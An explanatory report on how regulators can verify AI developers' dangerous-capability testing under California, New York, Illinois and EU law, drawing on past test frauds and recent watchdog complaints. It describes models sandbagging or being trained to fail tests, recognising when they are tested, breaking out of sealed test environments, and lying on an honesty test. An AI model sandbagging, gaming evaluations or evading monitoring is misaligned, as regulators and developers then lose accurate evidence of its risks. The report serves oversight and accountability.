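# Enforcing and verifying compliance with AI testing laws

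## What the testing laws demand and what a regulator must check

Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on how the largest AI developers assess their models for dangerous capabilities. The laws cover a small number of companies, each of which runs the tests itself, on models it controls, and then publishes or reports a summary of the results. Regulators therefore have to judge tests they did not run.

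The three states share a definition of the harm their laws address. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Information available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model does not count, so a developer testing for weapons knowledge must determine what the model adds beyond what a library or search engine provides.

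The state laws apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

### How a dangerous-capability assessment works

A dangerous-capability assessment tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. Staff choose tasks that stand in for the harm, run the model on them, score the results and compare the score with a threshold, the level at which the developer treats the model as dangerous and must respond in some way. The developer sets out its thresholds and responses in a safety framework, its document describing how it will test for and reduce severe risks.

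In a hypothetical example, a developer tests whether its new model could break into company networks unaided. Its staff build 40 practice servers, each with a security flaw and a hidden file, and count a server as broken into if the model retrieves the file. Under the developer's framework, a model that breaks into 20 or more servers needs extra safeguards before release.

The staff then pick a snapshot, one saved version of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A developer saves many snapshots and often keeps training the model after the test, so customers may receive a different version from the one tested.

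They also decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. Minimal elicitation is one plain instruction and one attempt. Extensive elicitation gives the model network-scanning tools, many attempts, and perhaps further training on similar problems. Suppose this model has a one-in-ten chance of breaking a given server on each attempt. With one attempt per server, it will break about 4 of the 40. With ten independent attempts, its chance of breaking each server at least once rises to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, and it will break about 26. The same model therefore scores far below the threshold with one attempt per server and above it with ten.

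Under-elicitation is testing with so little effort that the result understates what the model can do. A low score can also come from sandbagging, where the model performs below its ability, either because someone trained it to or of its own accord. A reader who sees only "4 of 40" cannot tell whether the model is weak at hacking or the score is low for one of these reasons.

### What the four regimes require

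California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York passed a rather different law in 2025 and then amended it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced a criterion based on computing power with California's $500 million revenue threshold. The new text is in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, and the codified *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

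Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It also starts to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to write and follow a framework and the requirement for an annual independent audit begin only on 1 January 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

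The EU's AI Act uses a different category, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Systemic risk is also broader than catastrophic risk because it includes serious effects on public health, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk AI systems", which are a separate category. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models within the Commission, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

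| Regime | Covered developers | What they must assess | What they must publish or report | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers; most duties fall on those above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk, by the method and thresholds in their own framework, including risk from internal use | Public: framework; summaries of assessments and results at each release. To the Office of Emergency Services (OES): internal-use summaries, every three months by default; critical safety incidents within 15 days | Attorney General |
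| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, with a framework that describes the method "in detail" | Public: as in California. To a new office in the Department of Financial Services: internal-use summaries; incidents within 72 hours; a statement of ownership and contacts | Attorney General; the office itself for missing or false ownership statements |
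| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028) | As in California | As in California | Public: as in California, with machine-readable summaries, plus a redacted annual audit report. To the state emergency agency: internal-use summaries; incidents within 72 hours (also to the Attorney General); a statement of ownership and contacts | Attorney General; the agency itself for missing or false ownership statements |
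| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Systemic risks at Union level, through state-of-the-art evaluation and adversarial testing | Public: summary of training content. To the AI Office: notification of the model; serious incidents without undue delay; test documentation on request | European Commission, through the AI Office |

The state laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes, and death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights or after the developer loses control of the model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A badly run assessment doesn't qualify, so developers don't have to report one as an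 incident.

A regulator must also check which developers a law covers. Revenue is fairly easy to establish, but usually only the developer knows how much computing power went into a model. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who falls under them. Smaller frontier developers, like large ones, must publish a basic report for each new model and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalties in all three state laws (capped in the low millions of dollars) apply only to large frontier developers.

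### Whose rules a developer can break

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use. The developer decides what the framework says. The law doesn't specify how many tasks a developer must run, how hard it must try to elicit a model's capabilities or where a threshold should lie. The developer can also revise its framework without anyone's approval, but if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

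SB 53 descends from SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the provisions that were dropped, including annual third-party audits and requirements to disclose testing. New York similarly narrowed RAISE. The version that passed in 2025 prohibited the release of a model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the text that replaced it contains no such ban.

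There is a case for leaving the rules to developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence while the technology is still changing. The companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and verifies their claims itself. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends mandated transparency as the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

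California penalises developers for failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a materially false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow their own framework. It does not penalise poor testing itself. If two developers each give their model one attempt at each of the 40 servers, the one whose framework committed to ten attempts per server is in breach, while the one that committed only to "appropriate testing" probably is not. A precise framework thus exposes its author to more liability than a vague one. New York's requirement to describe methods "in detail" discourages vagueness, and its new office can also write rules to implement the act. It is still unclear how much detail is enough, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count this among the choices California faces too.

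European law instead judges a provider by a standard set outside the company in every case. The European Union's *Article 55* obliges a provider to evaluate its model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model behave dangerously). Both of the imagined developers would have to meet the same requirement, whatever they had written beforehand. A provider may show compliance by following an approved code of practice until a harmonised European standard (a technical standard written at the Commission's request) is published. A provider that follows neither the code nor a standard must satisfy the Commission that it has complied by other adequate means.

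The European duty is still not easy to enforce, because the "state of the art" keeps changing and the AI Office would have to establish what good testing looked like on the date of the test. A Californian lawyer who can point to a specific framework may well have the simpler case.

### Four questions in rising order of difficulty

A regulator can check four things: whether the developer filed the document, whether it followed its own framework, whether its statements are true, and whether its testing was good enough. Passing one of these checks doesn't guarantee that a developer will pass the next.

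**Was a document filed?** In the American states, a regulator can check much of this by looking at the developer's website and the model's release date. The framework must be on the website, and the summaries of assessments must appear no later than the model's release. The check takes a little judgement because the framework must also be "compliant", so one that leaves out any of the ten topics fails. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, provided they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. Outsiders can see far less in Europe. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers to keep up-to-date documentation of their testing process and evaluation results, but they hand it over only when an authority requests it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August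 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

**Did the developer follow its own framework?** The regulator needs the version of the framework in force on the day of the test and a record of what the staff did. In the cyber example, it must find out whether staff gave the model ten attempts per server or one, which snapshot they tested, and who approved the release afterwards. A published summary will rarely settle these questions. From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit by someone with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor gets the unredacted documents and must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act's framework and disclosure duties. That wording leaves room for small departures, although the report must describe material ones.

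**Is what the developer states true?** Suppose the company writes that its model broke 4 of 40 servers under the procedure in its framework. The statement could be false because staff left out a second run that scored 26, or because the score belongs to an earlier snapshot than the one on sale. To find out, the regulator has to check original records or question people who were there. Even if the regulator proves the statement false, the developer may not be liable in the three states, because their laws excuse a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. That exception might cover an honest mix-up between two snapshots, but it would not cover a deliberate omission.

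**Was the testing good enough?** Suppose the framework calls for one attempt per server, the staff follow it, and the company reports 4 of 40 accurately and on time. The company has passed the first three questions, even though its model can break into 26 of the servers. Article 55 covers this case directly, but the state laws cover it only indirectly. If the developer committed in its framework to a named outside standard, weak testing may breach that commitment. If it went beyond reporting the score and announced that the model "cannot" carry out cyberattacks, the Attorney General could argue that the claim was misleading, and the company would answer that it reasonably believed its own test.

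To settle the matter, a regulator needs a second test of the same snapshot, made with more effort, which requires the developer to have kept that snapshot and to give access to it. If the model breaks 26 servers in the rerun, that proves the first test understated its ability, but if it breaks 4 again, a more skilled team might still have gotten a better result.

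## How falsified compliance tests were uncovered in other industries

The AI testing laws have barely any enforcement record yet, but makers of cars, drugs and chemicals have tested their own products for regulators for decades, and some cheated. Four of those frauds are publicly documented in detail. University researchers exposed one by measuring the product themselves, government inspectors exposed another by examining a laboratory's records, and insiders reported the other two.

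### Volkswagen's diesel emissions

A carmaker cannot sell a new model in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies it. The application includes results from an emissions test in which the car drives on rollers, called a dynamometer, through a fixed, published sequence of speeds. Among other requirements, the car's emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, must stay under a limit. From model year 2007 the EPA cut that limit by more than 90 per cent.

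Volkswagen admitted to cheating on U.S. diesel emissions tests in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, signed in January 2017. In 2006 its supervisors realised that they could not design a diesel that would both meet the new limit and attract American buyers. Engineers wrote software that recognised the test's published driving sequence. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where NOx sometimes rose to 35 times the limit. When engineers objected in autumn 2006, a supervisor told them to carry on and, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012 parts began to fail, apparently because some cars were staying in test mode on the road. Engineers then made the software check whether the steering wheel was being turned, which helped it identify tests because nobody steers on a dynamometer. Volkswagen installed this change in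 customers' cars as an "improvement".

The EPA had been catching such software and hardware, known as defeat devices, since the 1970s, but it missed Volkswagen's, which was found only through a test that the software did not recognise. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, explains that the problem did not show up in carmakers' own follow-up tests or in the EPA's spot checks, which covered only a few dozen vehicles a year.

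The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, funded that test to show European legislators that diesel cars could run cleanly, not to look for fraud. It expected American models to prove the point. It gave a team at West Virginia University about $69,000, according to slides the team later presented, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The team obtained three diesel cars, two from rental agencies and one from a private owner, loaded them with portable instruments and drove them around Californian cities in spring 2013.

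*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder et al., 2014) reported emissions from three diesel cars without naming the makes. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The same two cars passed easily in a state laboratory, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of about 0.044. The third car, a BMW, met the limit on most road routes, so a clean diesel was evidently possible.

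Regulators then needed almost a year and a half to get an explanation. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) asked increasingly specific questions and ran more tests, while Volkswagen offered false technical reasons and supposed fixes. Regulators finally threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, an employee told CARB, against supervisors' instructions, that the cars behaved differently on a dynamometer. The company admitted to the defeat device two weeks later. In those two weeks, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents after an in-house lawyer hinted that they should, though the company later recovered many of them.

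The software was in about 585,000 cars sold in the United States. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, paid a $2.8 billion fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, and accepted an outside monitor for up to three years. It had already agreed to spend about $11 billion on compensating owners and offsetting pollution. Prosecutors also indicted six executives and employees, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

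### Ranbaxy's drug data

Ranbaxy, an Indian company, relied on data it filed with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell its generic drugs in the United States. Some of the data came from stability tests, which show whether a drug keeps its strength and purity until its expiry date. The company stores samples in a chamber at a controlled temperature and humidity and tests them at set intervals, such as three, six and nine months.

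*Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (Florence, Luce and colleagues, 2013), from the law firm Skadden, summarises the facts Ranbaxy admitted. Staff at two plants ran stability tests weeks or months after the dates Ranbaxy gave the FDA, and ran some tests due at different intervals on the same day. They also kept samples awaiting testing in a refrigerator at 4°C, where most drugs decay more slowly than in a stability chamber. Consultants Ranbaxy had hired to audit its manufacturing pointed out the problems in 2003 and 2005, but the company still made false statements about its stability testing in annual reports to the FDA in 2006 and 2007.

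Dinesh Thakur, a director at Ranbaxy from 2003 to 2005, set up an office that oversaw the company's drug development and manufacturing data, so Thakur could compare that data with the company's filings. In April 2007 Thakur sued Ranbaxy under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. FDA inspectors had already documented violations of manufacturing rules at two Ranbaxy plants in 2006, and they found more at one of them in 2008. That year the FDA barred imports of about 30 Ranbaxy drugs, and in 2009 it accused the company of falsifying data and test results, as Business Standard recounted.

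The criminal case ended in May 2013, when Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. The $500 million settlement consisted of a $130 million fine, $20 million in forfeiture and $350 million for the civil claims. Thakur received about $48.6 million. According to *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'* (Eban, 2013), the court did not unseal Thakur's lawsuit until the day of the plea, six years after he filed it.

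Somebody had to see Ranbaxy's own records to discover that the dates in a report were false. An outside laboratory could have bought the company's tablets and measured their strength, but the results would not have revealed the false dates.

### Industrial Bio-Test's animal studies

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals for their manufacturers, who sent IBT's reports to regulators as evidence of safety. It was the largest laboratory of its kind. *Faking It*, Schneider's 1983 investigation, cites an estimate that IBT ran 35 to 40 per cent of all toxicology tests in the country.

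Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) ran a 22-month study in rats to see whether Naprosyn, an arthritis drug made by Syntex, was toxic or caused cancer over the long term. The FDA approved the drug in March 1976. Three months later, two FDA scientists and an investigator inspected the laboratory. Officials described the findings at a hearing published as the U.S. Senate's *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977* (1977). Original records were missing, the inspectors had doubts about which rat was which, and IBT had not reported all the tumours it observed. When the FDA examined another IBT study, of a soap ingredient called TCC, it could not establish how many animals had been used.

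In 1981 a grand jury alleged that some of the gaps existed because IBT had not done the work. The indictment, *United States of America vs. Joseph C. Calandra*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, charged IBT's president and three colleagues with a scheme that ran from about 1970 to 1977. It alleged that they invented the final blood and urine results for the Naprosyn rats, and that in two pesticide studies they reported 18 months of feeding when the studies lasted 14 and understated how many mice died. People inside the laboratory had noticed at the time. According to Schneider, Philip Smith, the technician writing the Naprosyn report in 1971, looked for the missing blood data and found a note that the final tests had been postponed.

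The FDA proposed to withdraw its approval of Naprosyn in October 1976. The law only required it to show that the application contained an untrue statement of material fact, even if the mistake was innocent, whereas the American AI laws excuse false statements made reasonably and in good faith. But the drug was still on sale the following March because the manufacturer was entitled to a hearing first. The FDA's chief counsel told senators that such companies had every incentive to prolong the process. The agency also had no power to make IBT list its other studies. Officials from several countries spent years auditing them, and American and Canadian scientists declared most of the important ones invalid. In 1983 a jury convicted three of the four defendants. The judge had declared a mistrial for the fourth, IBT's president Joseph Calandra, because he was ill.

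### Daihatsu's safety tests

Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, makes small cars, some of which other companies sell under their own names. Like other carmakers, it has to show that each model protects its occupants in a crash before a government approves the model for sale. Authorities witness some of the tests and rely on the company's own data for others.

In April 2023, after a whistleblower came forward, Daihatsu disclosed that it had cheated on side-impact tests affecting about 88,000 cars, most of them sold as Toyotas outside Japan. Staff had cut a notch into the door lining of the test cars, but not the cars sold to customers, to make the lining less likely to break with a sharp edge. A month later the company admitted that for two hybrid models it had submitted the crash test result for one side of the car as the result for the other side.

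In December 2023, an independent committee appointed by Daihatsu reported 174 irregularities in 25 kinds of test. They affected 64 models, including some no longer in production, and the oldest case dated from 1989. In some tests, staff had set off the airbags with a timer instead of the car's crash sensor. The committee blamed development schedules so tight that they left no time for a failed test. Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models, and in January 2024 Japan's transport ministry revoked its approval of three of them. The ministry retested the others and gradually cleared them for sale, so staff had apparently cheated on many tests that the cars could have passed.

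### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who exposed it | From the start of the cheating to exposure | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | University researchers, by measuring cars on the road; an employee then confirmed the cause | About 9 years (2006 to 2015), with cars on sale for about 6 | $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties; about $11 billion for owners and pollution; six people indicted |
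| Ranbaxy | A former director with knowledge of internal data; FDA inspectors | About 6 years (2003 to the FDA's accusation in 2009); 10 to the guilty plea | $500 million; about 30 drugs barred |
| Industrial Bio-Test | FDA inspectors, from missing and confused records | About 6 years (1970 to 1976) | Three people convicted; most important studies declared invalid |
| Daihatsu | A whistleblower, then an independent committee | About 34 years (1989 to 2023) | Three approvals revoked; all shipments halted for a time |

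The start dates are the earliest that the investigators could establish, so the true delays may be longer.

A more serious limitation is that the table includes only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show what share of all frauds these four represent. The average delay is also misleading, because undiscovered frauds have no end date and are left out of the calculation. Daihatsu's 34 years of cheating would be missing from the record too if one person had kept quiet.

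The same problem affects any comparison of how frauds were discovered. Outside researchers can only catch fraud in products they can obtain. If few frauds are known in products that never leave the company, companies may be testing those products honestly, or nobody may be able to check.

### Falsification, gaming and selective reporting

The companies cheated in different ways, and the AI laws would not treat all of them alike.

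**Falsification** means reporting something that did not happen. Examples include Ranbaxy's test dates, the blood results IBT allegedly invented, and the crash data Daihatsu submitted for the wrong side of the car.

**Gaming** means arranging for a product to behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, then reporting the test result accurately. Volkswagen's laboratory readings were genuine, but it deceived regulators by leaving the software out of its application and certifying that the cars complied. Daihatsu's notched door lining was also gaming. Gaming can be hard to tell from ordinary engineering, because any manufacturer will tune a product to a test it knows in advance. Even the BMW in the West Virginia study emitted about ten times the limit on a mountain route. At the time of the scandal, Yacobucci noted that other diesels had also exceeded limits on the road without their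 makers being accused of using defeat devices. A large gap between results in testing and in ordinary use is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove cheating.

**Selective reporting** means giving true results and leaving out inconvenient ones. None of the four cases is a pure example. IBT comes closest, since the indictment alleged that its TCC report omitted a pathologist's finding of harm at the lowest dose, but the report also allegedly contained false statements. Pure cases may be rare in the record because an investigator can check every number in the report and find nothing wrong.

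In the example of the 40 practice servers, a developer would falsify the result if it reported that the model broke into 4 servers when it broke into 26. It would report selectively if it ran the test twice, scored 4 and 26, and published only the 4. A carmaker games a test to make its product look good, but an AI developer may want its model to look weak. To game the test, the developer could train the model to fail on practice servers but still be able to break into real ones.

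The state laws' ban on materially false or misleading statements covers a deliberately falsified score, and probably the missing second run. Gaming is harder to punish under these laws because the developer ran the test and reported the score correctly. As with weak testing, the Attorney General would need to find a misleading claim or a broken promise in the framework. Enforcement would be harder still if a model sandbagged without anyone having trained it to. The effect would resemble that of Volkswagen's software, but no engineer would have written the behavior and no emails would show supervisors approving it.

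### Which discovery routes work for AI models

Outsiders can test a released AI model through its public interface, probably for less than the West Virginia team spent. A university group could build its own practice servers and count how many the model breaks. If it broke far more than the developer reported, regulators would have the same kind of warning the road tests gave them.

The comparison would be weaker for AI models, though. The West Virginia team ran the same cars through both the official test and the road test, so it could rule out a difference between vehicles. An outside group usually doesn't have the developer's test tasks and settings, and can't be sure that the interface serves the version the developer tested. Safeguards on the public version may also block hacking requests, which would hide an ability of the underlying model. Volkswagen couldn't know that a rented Jetta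 was carrying instruments, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own servers can see the requests and may recognise a test.

Outsiders can no longer test a model this way once its developer withdraws it. The Volkswagens stayed on the road for years after certification, and anyone could rent one. A withdrawn snapshot exists only on the developer's servers, if the developer has kept it, and outsiders never had access to snapshots meant for internal use. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep testing it.

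**Examining the original records.** The IBT inspectors could tell that something was wrong without repeating a 22-month rat study, because they had access to the laboratory and knew what to expect in its files. The same approach could work for AI tests, including tests of internal models, because software can log every attempt automatically. But a missing log is suspicious only if the developer should have kept it, and the FDA adopted detailed rules on laboratory records only after scandals like this one. Logs are also easy to delete. Volkswagen's employees deleted thousands of files within weeks, and investigators were fortunate that so many could be recovered.

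Insiders knew about the cheating in all four cases, often years before any regulator did. They can report it even if a product isn't on sale, which makes their reports especially important for internal models. However, an insider needs to have seen enough evidence to recognize the cheating. Thakur's job gave access to data from across the company. An AI developer's employee who sees only the published summary, or only one run of the test, may be unable to tell that the two don't match.

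Volkswagen held out after the road tests and confessed only when regulators threatened to keep its next models off the market. None of the three American states can make that threat, because their laws let a developer release an AI model without anyone's approval. Their Attorneys General would start from a position more like the FDA's with Naprosyn, trying to build a case while the product remains on sale.

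## Reading documents at a desk versus inspecting on site

A desk review checks compliance using only the documents a company publishes or sends to the regulator, while an on-site inspection adds access to staff, systems and original records. The inspectors who caught Industrial Bio-Test went to its laboratory and asked for the original records. Regulators of AI developers will mostly start with desk reviews. These are cheap, and outsiders can do them without permission, so they have produced most of the allegations so far.

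### What a reviewer can check from documents

The reviewer works mainly from three documents. The safety framework contains the developer's promises. The system card, released with each model, describes that model's tests and safeguards. The risk report covers the company's models together and argues that the overall danger is acceptable. For instance, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases its case about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) on eight claims, the first of which is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

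Checking for completeness is the simplest task. The reviewer determines whether the developer filed a compliant document by looking for each topic the law requires.

Next, the reviewer compares each promise in the framework with the matching passage in the system card to check whether the developer followed its own framework. The reviewer can find a promised step that the developer left out or openly did differently, but can't confirm that staff carried out a step the developer describes.

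The last check is whether the dates, model versions, numbers of attempts and scores are consistent with each other and support the conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for a coding model released that February, contains many such details. OpenAI ran each of its hacking puzzles 16 times and scored the model on whether it would succeed at least once in 12 attempts. On a test of real flaws in web applications, it measured success on a single attempt because it wanted to know how consistent the model was. Technical problems limited that test to 34 of the 40 challenges. Outside experts spent 3,526 hours attacking the safeguards, but they tested earlier models, the last of which was GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI thought the difference was unlikely to change the results much.

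OpenAI disclosed all of this itself, and none of it is evidence of bad faith. A regulator could reasonably ask what was in the six missing challenges, or whether the newer model would have got past the safeguards more easily. The answers would help the regulator judge whether the company's statements are true and its testing good enough, but they aren't in the documents.

### The complaints against OpenAI

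The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, both times by comparing its published documents.

The first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at that level. In the system card, OpenAI said it monitored how staff used the model, but only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report on internal deployment. The Midas Project concluded that OpenAI had gone ahead without safeguards it had promised.

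OpenAI rejected this and said it was confident in its compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. OpenAI concluded from substitute tests and the judgment of its experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

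The text partly supports both the Midas Project and OpenAI. The table's entry on safeguards contains no condition about autonomy, which favours the Midas Project. The neighbouring entry, on the risk those safeguards address, begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", and a later table ties a misalignment report to that capability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the documents unambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release and could not prove the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI had conceded in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

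A court might well find for either side on the wording. It would also have to decide which document bound OpenAI in February, since the company wrote its Frontier Governance Framework with the new laws in mind but did not publish it until May. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the outcome would depend on what the model could do, which reading more documents could not establish.

The September complaint is simpler. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI committed to assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers.

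OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied, and noted that it publishes its findings in system cards. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulatory requirements. OpenAI had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the Preparedness Framework and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk, so it did not seem to be hiding an alarming result. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so the older assessments could not replace an assessment for that tier.

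Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the system cards whether the company never assigned the tiers or assigned them and kept them private. A regulator could find out by sending the company a letter. California's Attorney General may have sent one, but in February the office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

The same method has revealed problems elsewhere. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, reports that xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and the company argued that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. Google released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode in February 2026 that more than doubled an earlier model's score on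 a reasoning test. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, Google first said the existing ones applied, then said it had run additional ones.

Each of these complaints is about either a missing statement or a mismatch between two statements, and none shows that a test was too weak. In the example of the 40 practice servers, a careful reader of the system card might object to the single attempt per server, but could not know that more attempts would have raised the score from 4 to 26.

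### What unpublished evidence adds

A desk review can be much better when the reviewer sees unpublished documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done several desk reviews for Anthropic. For its March 2026 review of the risks of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

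METR's review in October 2026 was more critical. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report and called the review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

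Some examples appeared only in the internal version, and after reading them the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company can have good reason to withhold such examples, because a list of gaps in a monitoring system can help people evade it. Still, anyone who reviewed only the public report would have judged the monitoring too favourably. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review too, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

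METR's next project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, came closer to an inspection. Its staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing researchers and examining internal data on unreleased models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares how Anthropic described the speed-up in the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a factor of two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence may well have been true, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was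 to two. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Requests for records can also prompt a company to examine itself more closely. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August its staff were assembling transcripts that METR had asked for when they found a fourth incident, from January, in a set the search had missed, so the discovery did not depend on METR's skill. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search that followed, which covered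 roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

### How resident inspectors work

Some regulators station inspectors at the companies they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Under its rules, the owner must give them office space and the same immediate access that regular plant employees have, and staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming. Residents walk through the plant, watch tests, read the operators' logs and attend meetings. The largest American banks similarly host teams of federal examiners, who read internal risk reports, question managers and choose loan files to check for themselves.

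An AI inspector would do much the same with different material. For the 40 servers, the inspector would ask for every run of the test, including those the company did not report, and for evidence that the tested snapshot was the one described in the system card. They would interview the engineers separately, without their managers, and ask whether anyone had proposed more attempts and been turned down. They would read the messages and minutes behind the decision to release. They might also choose five servers at random and watch staff repeat the test. This would provide strong evidence of whether the company had followed its framework and told the truth. It could also help with the quality of the testing, but only if the inspector knew how to get more out of the model than the staff had.

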